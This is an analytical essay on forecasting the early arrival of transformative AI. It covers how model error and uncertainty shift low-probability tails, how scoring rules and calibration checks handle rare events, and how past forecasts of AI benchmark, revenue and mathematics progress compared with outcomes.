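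A separate argument for the same conclusion reduces this doubt, but only if it can be right when the first is wrong. The three versions of Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast set one quantity in the same model in different ways, so a fault elsewhere in the model could affect them all. If each version instead had an independent 20% chance of being unsound, the chance that all three were unsound would be only 0.8%.

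### How far can the number move?

Suppose a model gives a 4% chance of arrival within two years, and there is a 20% chance that the model is wrong. Nothing is known about the probability in that case, so call it q. The overall probability is

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × q

The probability is 3.2% if q is zero and 23.2% if q is 100%. Statisticians call this a contamination bound because it treats the forecast as a mixture of the model's distribution and an unknown one.

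| Chance that the model is wrong | Range if the model gives 4% | Range if the model gives 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8% to 8.8% | 9.5% to 14.5% |
| 20% | 3.2% to 23.2% | 8% to 28% |
| 50% | 2% to 52% | 5% to 55% |

The width of each range equals the chance that the model is wrong, and most of the range lies above the model's figure. If that chance is 20%, a low probability can fall by at most a fifth but could rise to several times the model's figure.

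The bound on the 10th percentile is even less informative on the early side. With a 20% chance that the model is wrong, the mixture must reach 10% by the time the model's curve reaches 12.5%. If the model's 10th percentile is the end of 2028, and it spreads another 8% evenly over 2029, the corrected 10th percentile can be no later than April 2029. But it could be as early as today, because the unknown distribution might put all its probability on an immediate arrival. This is possible whenever the chance that the model is wrong is at least 10%.

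These are limits, and no reasonable forecaster would set q to 100%. Raising the 4% to 10% would require a q of 34%. A q that high is a strong claim about the next two years, and doubt about the model alone doesn't justify it.

### Does doubt make early arrival more likely?

People sometimes argue that because timeline models could be wrong, early arrival must be more likely than the models suggest. One objection is that extra uncertainty might just as well lower the probability. Ord and colleagues considered a similar objection to their own argument, and replied that practically any alternative to a figure like one in a billion is higher. By the same reasoning, practically any alternative to an extremely high probability is lower.

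A 10% chance within a few years is not low enough for this reply to work. Doubt about the model raises the figure if early arrival is more than 10% likely when the model fails, and lowers it if it is less likely. The forecaster therefore needs a fallback probability in case the model is worthless. The table assumes a 20% chance that it is. The first two fallbacks in the table come from forecasts for somewhat different milestones, so the figures are only illustrations.

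| Fallback chance within three years | Result if the model gives 4% | Result if the model gives 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8%, from Davidson's count of past years | 3.4% | 8.2% |
| 10%, from Ord's personal timeline | 5.2% | 10% |
| 30%, invented | 9.2% | 14% |

Some forecasters have treated doubt about a model as a reason to expect later dates. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts, Halstead gave "unknown unknowns" as one reason for cutting his model's 70% for AC by January 2030 to 60%. He also cut its figure for January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. One way to get the same numbers is to give the model a 20% chance of being wrong and, in that case, use fallback probabilities of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Doubt will usually lower a probability of 70%, which can fall a long way, but it may barely change the early tail. If the model gives 10% by some earlier date and the fallback is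 2%, the same 20% chance of error lowers the result only to 8.4%.

Lifland also moved his forecast later to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes. He was glad he had done the same with the *AI 2027* model, but he made a smaller allowance this time because the new model was better tested. Three months later, he and the other forecasters all thought SAR, a more demanding milestone than AC, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. If they are right, his allowance moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

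Whether a low percentile should move earlier or later depends on what the model is likely to have left out. Adding an overlooked requirement can only make the forecast later, while adding another way to reach the milestone can only make it earlier. Suppose a model gives a 4% chance that AI will meet all the known requirements within two years. An overlooked requirement with an independent 50% chance of being met in time cuts this to 2%. If the model instead overlooked a route with an independent 3% chance of success in that time, the 4% rises to 6.9%.

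Both kinds of omission occur. Until 2026, the AI Futures Model ignored the time needed to train a new AI before software improvements could take effect. Adding this step lowered the model's probability of very fast progress after AC. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which Ord and colleagues describe, an omission instead led to an underestimate. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked lithium-7 reactions that supplied most of the energy.

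Halstead adjusted for both possibilities when forecasting the time from AC to TED-AI. He thought automated research into computer hardware, which the model left out, would make very long gaps unlikely, so he drew a maximum gap for each run of two years, five years, ten years or infinity, with equal probability. He thought the model might also have left out sequential steps, so he gave each run a 25% chance of a minimum gap of six months. The minimum gap thins the early tail for TED-AI without changing the one for AC. Adjusting for specific omissions is more informative than making a general allowance for error, because anyone who disagrees can say which omission they think is more likely.

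A forecaster may already have allowed for the chance that the model is wrong. Lifland's published percentiles include such an allowance, but his model's output doesn't. Anyone who widens the published distribution for the same reason counts that doubt twice.

### When every step is uncertain

When an outcome requires a chain of steps, accounting for doubt about each step can seem to lower the outcome's probability even though it only changes the typical case. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by a charitable fund, analyses the risk that out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. Multiplying 42 survey respondents' average answers for six steps gave 18.7%. After accounting for uncertainty about each step, the essay gives a best estimate of about 1.6% and argues that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

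Suppose an early arrival requires two steps, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%. The forecaster considers the two values equally likely and independent between steps. The chance of an early arrival is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, depending on which values are right. Three of the four cases are at or below 9%, but the average of all four is 25%, the same as multiplying the average probability of each step, 50% by 50%.

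The average is the probability of early arrival, given what the forecaster knows. Uncertainty about the steps makes a low chance more typical without lowering that overall probability. If the two steps are either both easy or both hard, the average rises to 41%, just as correlated inputs put more probability in the early tail of a simulation.

### Uncertainty about the spread

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman gives a mathematical reason why doubt fattens tails. He starts with a quantity that follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If y is the quantity's distance from its average and s is the standard deviation, the curve's height is proportional to exp(−y² / 2s²), which shrinks extremely fast as y grows.

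Now suppose that s is unknown and the forecaster has to estimate it from n observations. The forecast then averages over many bell curves, some wide and some narrow. Far from the centre, almost all the probability comes from the wide ones. The averaged curve is proportional to

(1 + y² / (n × v))^(−(n + k)/2)

where v is the average squared distance from the centre in the sample and k describes the forecaster's initial beliefs about s. This is a Student-t distribution, and its tails shrink only like a power of y. With five observations and a standard choice of k = 1, the chance of a value more than five sample standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 490. The normal distribution gives 1 in 3.5 million. At two standard deviations the difference is much smaller, 5.1% compared with 2.3%.

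Weitzman used this to prove what he called the dismal theorem. In his model of climate damage, the probability of a disaster falls as a power of its size, but the value of extra resources to the survivors grows exponentially. So the amount that people today should give up to guarantee one more unit of future consumption has no upper limit. To get a finite answer, he sets a minimum level of consumption based on how much society would pay to avoid its own destruction. But the answer grows without limit as that payment rises, however many observations there are.

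In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Weitzman noted that the infinity disappears if the initial beliefs give very large values of s sufficiently little probability, or if something limits the total damage. But he argued that the answer may still be huge and may depend on a cut-off that nobody knows how to choose. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particulars.

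The infinite result doesn't carry over to arrival dates, because nothing can arrive before today and the early tail therefore stops at zero years. Weitzman mentions a formula in which a feedback g multiplies warming by 1/(1 − g), so warming grows without limit as g approaches 1. If AI research had the same kind of feedback, ten years of work would take two years with g at 0.8, one year at 0.9 and six months at 0.95, and the time would approach zero as g approached 1.

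The tail can still fatten if the forecaster works with the logarithm of the waiting time, which has no lower limit. The table uses the earlier lognormal example, with a median of 10 years and a 90th percentile of 40, but with a spread estimated from hypothetical observations instead of a known one. The estimated spread is the same in every column.

| Chance of arrival within | Spread known | Spread from 5 observations | Spread from 1 observation |
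|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.3% | 2.0% | 11% |
| 1 year | 1.7% | 4.3% | 14% |
| 2 years | 6.8% | 9.8% | 19% |
| 2.5 years | 10% | 12.8% | 21% |
| 10 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With five observations, uncertainty about the spread raises a 10% chance to only about 13%, but it multiplies the six-month chance by about seven, from 0.3% to 2%. The chance of waiting more than 200 years rises by the same amount. The median stays at 10 years, so this adjustment can't correct a forecast that is too early or too late as a whole.

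The last column is closer to the situation in AI, although AI has no observed arrival dates at all. With no observations, Weitzman's formula gives a distribution only if the forecaster supplies more definite beliefs about the spread, and those beliefs determine how fat the tail is. The forecaster may also know something that rules out the earliest dates. If the milestone requires an AI that nobody has begun to train, and training takes at least six months, the chance of arrival within six months is zero in every column.

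## Can a low-probability forecast be checked?

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that transformative AI will arrive within three years, and another gives 1%. If it doesn't arrive in that time, the evidence favours the 1% forecaster by 1.1 to 1, because they gave that outcome a 99% chance and the other forecaster gave it 90%. If it does arrive, the evidence favours the 10% forecaster by 10 to 1.

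A reader who initially trusted the 1% and 10% forecasters equally would be 52% confident in the 1% forecaster after three years without an arrival, and 91% confident in the 10% forecaster after an arrival. Non-arrival, which both forecasters expect, provides almost no information, and it would take about 24 separate non-arrivals to balance one arrival. Even an arrival wouldn't show that 10% was the right number, since it would favour a forecaster who said 50% over the 10% forecaster by 5 to 1.

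### How many forecasts would be enough?

A longer record helps. Suppose a forecaster has given a 10% chance to each of many events, and a critic suspects that such events happen only 5% of the time. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the American standards agency, gives the number of cases needed to tell two rates apart:

N = ((a × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

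Here p₀ is the rate that the tester assumes until the data contradict it, and p₁ is the rate that the test should detect. Setting a to 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly rejecting p₀ to 5%, and setting b to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting p₁ if it is the true rate. For rates of 5% and 10%, this gives

((1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.3) / 0.05)² ≈ 149

or about 150 cases. A correction that NIST recommends raises this to about 170. Larger errors show up sooner. By an exact calculation, telling 1% from 10% takes 29 cases.

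The formula assumes independent cases, but forecasts about AI are far from independent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty AI events a 10% chance every year, and progress is unusually fast in one year out of ten. Each event has a 55% chance of happening in a fast year and a 5% chance in any other year. The 10% forecast is right, because 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%. But in nine years out of ten, only about one of the twenty events happens, and the forecast seems twice as high as it should be. In a fast year about eleven happen, and the forecast seems far too low.

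Any two of these events in the same year have a correlation of 0.25. A set of n events with correlation ρ is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the twenty are equivalent to 3.5. Asking a thousand questions a year would raise that only to 4. At 3.5 a year, it takes 43 years to collect the equivalent of 150 independent cases.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that forecasters can exploit such correlations. Someone predicting American politics in 2025 from 2023 could pick a winner of the presidential election and answer every question as if that result were certain. They would have a 50% chance of being right, and would be more likely to top a ranking than if they reported their real uncertainty. For AI, the shared cause is the speed of progress, so a few fast years would make everyone who gave early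 dates a high probability look skilled, and a few slow years would do the same for the sceptics.

*ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasting ability, acknowledges that it treats questions as independent and may therefore overstate confidence in its results. It cites the variety of its subjects as some reassurance, but a set of questions about AI progress would lack that variety. A varied record may also reveal little about an event without close precedents, as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues for existential risk from AI. A superforecaster's record on elections and wars is evidence of good judgement, but it doesn't test any particular 10% forecast about AI.

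### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually compare records with a scoring rule, which turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating what they believe. One example is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Another is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

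If the true chance is 10%, these are the average penalties:

| Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 5% | 0.093 | 0.346 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.362 |

Both scores are best for a forecast of 10%, but the Brier score ranks 1% above 20%, while the logarithmic score does the reverse. The choice of score can therefore determine whether a forecast with too thin a tail ranks above one with too fat a tail.

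Rare events also have little effect on an average Brier score. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but learns nothing about the coin tosses gets an average of about 0.125. One who learns nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses gets about 0.10, which is better because lower scores are better.

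Checking calibration alone can also mislead. If 100 cardinals are candidates for pope, a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom is elected, is less well calibrated on that election but much more useful.

### Scoring a percentile

AI timeline forecasts often consist of a few dates, which forecasters can score with the quantile score, also called the pinball score. If q is the stated 10th percentile and y is the arrival date, the penalty is

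0.1 × (y − q) if arrival comes after q

0.9 × (q − y) if arrival comes before q

Moving q a month later lowers the penalty by 0.1 months if arrival comes after q and raises it by 0.9 months if arrival comes before q. These effects balance when the chance of arrival before q is 10%, so forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the 10th percentile they actually believe.

Suppose one forecaster's 10th percentile is two years away and another's is five.

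| Arrival after | Penalty for 2 years | Penalty for 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 3 years | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 years | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 30 years | 2.8 | 2.5 |

If five years pass without an arrival, the later percentile is ahead by 0.3, whatever happens afterwards. An arrival within two years would instead put the earlier percentile ahead by 2.7. As with the two probabilities above, the earlier date's advantage in the unusual outcome is much larger than the later date's advantage in the usual one.

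So few observations fall in the tails that scores for single tail percentiles vary too much to rank forecasting systems, according to *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (2021), a study of electricity forecasts. Epidemic forecasters often score several percentiles together, using methods such as those in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020). One of these methods adds the width of an interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it. For AI timelines, that width would depend mostly on the late percentile. Moving the early end of Lifland's August 2026 interval for AC by six months would change its width by about 1%.

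### The forecaster's dilemma

Journalists and the public tend to review forecasts after something dramatic happens. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can make a bad forecaster look better than a perfect one.

They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each partly predictable and partly random. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part. The unconditional forecaster knew only how outcomes vary in the long run. The extremist knew as much as the perfect forecaster but raised every forecast by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. The table gives their average penalties under the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold (for a timeline, these would be dates).

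| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist does best on the outcomes that people remember, despite being by far the worst forecaster overall. This happens when outcomes are hard to predict. If the random part is small enough, the perfect forecaster does better even on the extremes.

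Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in forecasts of American growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The model that was best over all quarters did poorly when they scored only the most extreme tenth of quarters. On those quarters, all four models also seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

The bias affects honest forecasters too. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then checks whether anyone had predicted the demand. On such days demand will usually exceed even a calibrated forecast, because high demand is what prompted the check. A forecaster who expects reviews only after disasters has a reason to exaggerate the risk.

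To check low-probability forecasts, a reviewer should group them by the probability stated rather than by outcome. This means collecting every event that someone gave 10%, including the forgotten ones, and counting how many occurred.

Every forecast deadline for transformative AI so far has passed without its arrival, so a review of past deadlines gives the best score to whoever said 0%. If it does arrive, attention will probably shift to the people who had always said it was imminent.

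### What no score can detect

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, under any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

Their proof mixes a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. The expected penalty rises by at most

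λ / (1 − λ) × K

where K depends on the two distributions but not on λ. As λ shrinks, the extra penalty disappears. But however small λ is, the heavier distribution eventually dominates the far tail of the mixture.

For example, suppose the true chance that a flood exceeds height x is e^(−x), and a forecaster gives 99.9% weight to that distribution and 0.1% to one where the chance is 1/(1 + x)². At a height of 2, the true chance and the forecast are both about 13.5%. At a height of 20, the true chance is about 1 in 485 million and the forecast is about 1 in 441,000, which is about 1,100 times too high. Both numbers are so close to zero that the Brier score hardly distinguishes them.

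The theorem covers properties of the extreme end of a distribution, such as the shape parameter of extreme value theory or the highest possible value. The same reasoning applies to the lowest possible value. So average scores can't reliably show whether a timeline should have an earliest possible date, as Kwa's model does, or should assign a tiny probability to dates right up to the present.

The theorem doesn't rule out scoring a 10th percentile or the probability of arrival by 2028. Brehmer and Strokorb note that percentiles are less extreme and easier to score, although real samples may still be too small. The shortage of cases is therefore a bigger obstacle than the theorem for the early tail as a whole, though the theorem matters more for claims about a 0.1% chance next month.

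### Weighted scores and tail calibration

A reviewer who cares about early dates can use a threshold-weighted score, which adds up the Brier scores only for the thresholds of interest. Researchers use it to compare weather models on heavy rain, as in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025).

Suppose one forecaster gives cumulative probabilities of 4%, 10%, 18% and 28% that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030, and a sceptic gives 1%, 3%, 6% and 10%. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2030, the forecaster's penalty is 0.12 and the sceptic's is 0.01. If it arrives in 2028, the penalties are 2.00 and 2.63. Their views about 2050 don't affect these scores.

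In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a score of this kind put the extremist back in last place. It remained proper because it used every outcome and limited only the thresholds. But weighting doesn't add information, so if no outcome reaches the region of interest, the forecast with the thinner tail there always wins, even if the true distribution has a fat tail. In further simulations with 100 observations, tests using very extreme thresholds tended to favour the thinner-tailed forecast even when the data came from the fatter-tailed distribution. Lerch and colleagues concluded that weighted scores generally have little advantage over ordinary ones in telling forecasts apart.

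In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) propose a two-part check of the tail itself. To apply this to early arrivals, a reviewer would first divide the number of early arrivals by the expected number, which is the sum of the probabilities forecasters gave to early arrival. With 200 forecasts of 10%, the expected number is 20, so 30 arrivals would give a ratio of 1.5, suggesting the tails were too thin, and 10 would give 0.5, suggesting they were too fat. The reviewer would then check the dates of the early arrivals. If the forecasts are right, half of the arrivals before the 10th percentile should also come before the 5th.

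Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee tail calibration. Allen and colleagues compared two ways of correcting rain forecasts at 112 European weather stations. The methods' average scores were within about 1% of each other, but the method with the slightly better score had tails that were far too thin. They found this with 81,548 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, of which roughly 400 exceeded the highest threshold, and nobody has a comparable dataset for AI milestones.

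### Predictions that an early arrival requires

Forecasters can learn something before the deadline if an early arrival has to pass through an earlier step. Let E be the early arrival and M the step. Then

P(E) = P(M) × P(E | M)

If a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the step happens by its deadline, and a 25% chance of early arrival if it does, the early tail is 10%. The chance of early arrival rises to 25% if the step happens by the deadline and falls to zero if it doesn't.

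Whether this also tests the original forecast depends on why people disagree. The table compares the 10% forecaster with the 1% forecaster.

| Source of disagreement | If the step happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the step: 40% or 4% | 10 to 1 for the 10% forecaster | 1.6 to 1 for the 1% forecaster |
| Chance of arrival after it: 25% or 2.5% | No evidence for either | No evidence for either |

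In the first row, even a failed step is better evidence than three uneventful years, and it comes sooner. The second row resembles the dispute over whether automated AI research would quickly transform everything else, because both sides of that dispute may expect the automation itself. Useful steps are hard to find for long-run questions generally. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call good proxies for distant outcomes "elusive".

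The *AI 2027* scenario contains many such steps. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a method of writing down a detailed path, measuring how fast events follow it, and adjusting the rest of the forecast to match. It found that progress in 2025 was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, but adjusting the forecast requires an assumption about future speed. If progress accelerates sharply near the end, it may look slow for most of the path even when the arrival is early.

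The steps to check for also depend on the model. For progress as fast as in *AI 2027*, the project's original model implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, while its newer model implied about a year. A two-month horizon would be well ahead of schedule by the original model but well behind by the newer one. In February 2026, the forecasters expected to learn a lot from such measurements but doubted that the measurements would show by the end of the year whether AI would take off in 2027. The last steps before the forecast AI arrives are the most informative, but they leave the least time to prepare.

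### Backcasts

A modeller can also test a model on the past by giving it only the data available in, say, 2022 and comparing its forecast for 2025 with what happened. This test gives an immediate result, but the modeller already knows what happened in 2025.

Paleka and colleagues describe several ways hindsight can leak into tests of forecasters on past questions. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a forecaster on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer, it must be no. Backcasts of transformative AI have a similar flaw. Because transformative AI hasn't arrived, the model that assigned the least probability to early arrival always scores best.

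Backcasts are more useful for quantities that have changed, such as time horizons, uplift or revenue. They can show that a model is bad. For example, running the *AI 2027* model backwards gave an implausible speed for past research. Passing a backcast is weaker evidence than failing one, because modellers choose their curves and inputs after seeing the data. They may also choose measures that they know became important, which could make past progress look more predictable than it was.

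Backcasts can also test whether a forecasting model's ranges are wide enough. Paleka and colleagues recommend using several separate periods and moving the forecast date each time, so that one lucky guess doesn't determine the result. METR's time-horizon data starts with an AI model from 2019, which leaves room for only two separate three-year periods. If the periods were independent, progress would fall in the fastest 10% of a calibrated forecast both times only about 1% of the time, so that result would suggest the ranges are probably too narrow on the fast side. Progress staying out of the fastest 10% both times would be weak evidence that the ranges are wide enough. This would happen 81% of the time with a calibrated model, and still 64% of the time with one that gave a 10% chance to speeds whose true chance was 20%.

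## How have low-probability forecasts about AI turned out?

Since 2021, forecasters have given probabilities for what AI would achieve by particular dates, and many of those dates have passed. AI has mostly done better on tests than they expected, especially in mathematics. But company leaders' boldest predictions for 2025 failed, and AI has had much less effect on jobs and output than those predictions implied.

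Many of the forecasts were for a score on a fixed date. The upper tail of such a forecast corresponds to the early tail of a date forecast, because a 10% chance that AI will score at least 80% by the end of 2026 is also a 10% chance that it will first reach 80% by then.

### Two tests, two years

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best AI test scores as of each June until 2025. The two main tests were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The best score on MATH at the time was about 7%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022. By then a Google model had scored 50.3%, which they had expected to take years longer.

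Part of the error came from Hypermind's software, which sometimes limited how wide a forecast could be. One forecaster, commenting on Steinhardt's first review, *AI forecasting one year in*, thought there was a 40% chance that their 90% interval would have included the MMLU result if the software had allowed a wider range. They were 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above their 95th percentile.

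Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 a year ahead. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had a month more information, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. So at least some people could forecast a year of progress on these tests reasonably well.

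### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. By 2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the AI results:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
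|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' first-round forecasts for MATH were even lower. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Google's model had just reached. They raised it later, but by August 2023 the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' new 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU result would exceed their 95th percentile for that benchmark. Both results ended up just below those thresholds.

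Suppose each of the first three percentages is the chance that the forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If their forecasts were calibrated, each percentage would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the three were also independent, the chance that all of them would be 20.1% or lower, as the superforecasters' were, would be 0.201³, or 0.8%. The chance that all three would be 43.5% or lower, as the experts' were, would be 8%. But the scores are not independent, since the same improvements in language models raised all three. If they were perfectly correlated, the two chances would be about 20% and 44%. The superforecasters' record therefore looks poor but not impossible for calibrated forecasters, and the experts' record is fairly ordinary.

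The superforecasters overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

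### People who expected fast progress

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey with a very different group. The 421 respondents, many of them early in AI careers, forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the outcomes and also reports how many of their 80% intervals contained the truth:

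| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
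| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

These are the best data on whether AI forecasters' ranges are wide enough. About 702 of 906 intervals (77.5%) contained the outcome, close to the 80% that calibrated forecasters would achieve. But the results differed greatly between questions, and there were only seven outcomes. If revenue had grown more slowly, dozens of the intervals that missed would have contained the outcome.

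The revenue forecasts were far too low. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even with the correct starting figure, a forecast of tripling would have been too low, at $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting three times the actual level.

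Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. If the increases were independent, these forecasts would imply a chance of 0.6 × 0.65 × 0.3, or about 12%, that all three would happen.

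Epoch AI thinks the 30% was too low mainly because respondents underestimated how much AI could help people with little training in biology. Biology experts and superforecasters made a similar mistake in another Forecasting Research Institute study. Their median forecast was that AI would match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving around 2030, but it did so in 2025. The median doesn't show how much probability they gave to 2025, so this result could have been in their early tail or only somewhat earlier than they expected.

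### Eighteen months of surprises

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel, reviewed his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred.

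Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel predicted. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

The AI Digest respondents made their forecasts earlier than Todd, yet they were almost exactly right about FrontierMath at the end of 2025. The same score therefore surprised one group but not the other. Not every forecast for that test was too low, either. In May 2025, the Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey thought 75% by the end of the year would be a reasonable forecast.

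Todd attributes his errors partly to the trend he chose. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, though both are about the same amount of progress on the curves that such scores tend to follow.

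Three of Todd's five formal forecasts had outcomes inside his intervals, and in the other two, AI progressed much faster than his intervals covered. If these were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would do this badly or worse about a quarter of the time. If they were 50% intervals, three out of five is about what a calibrated forecaster would get.

Progress on METR's time horizons was also fast. When the LEAP researchers opened a survey on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes. In under three weeks, AI had made almost 90% of the progress that experts expected for the rest of the year, counted in doublings. But these forecasts are medians, which half of all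 outcomes should exceed, so this result alone doesn't show that anyone's tail was too thin.

Earlier surveys contain similar errors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that experts in mid-2022 expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later.

### A Millennium Prize problem

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI solved a second, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*). On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, published a proof of a third, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians checked it with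 several programs the next day, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Hardly anyone expected this so soon. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought AI was 27 years away from solving a problem of this kind. More than 1,000 researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, and their median forecast was about 2054.

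These two figures are medians, but other forecasters gave lower percentiles. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, as Tetlock and Karger (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel's experts also gave shorter-term probabilities:

| Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
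| Todd | 7% by December 2027 |
| Metaculus crowd, mid-2026 | 26.5% before 2030, 50% by December 2035 |

The event therefore happened before the LEAP experts' 10th-percentile date. Todd called his own 7% "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

The December 2024 median doesn't show what those researchers thought about 2026. For a rough estimate, the gamma curve that fits the typical HLMI answers in the 2023 survey can be stretched until its median is 29 years away. The stretched curve gives a probability of less than 2% for the first two years. The average over all respondents was probably higher, as it was for HLMI.

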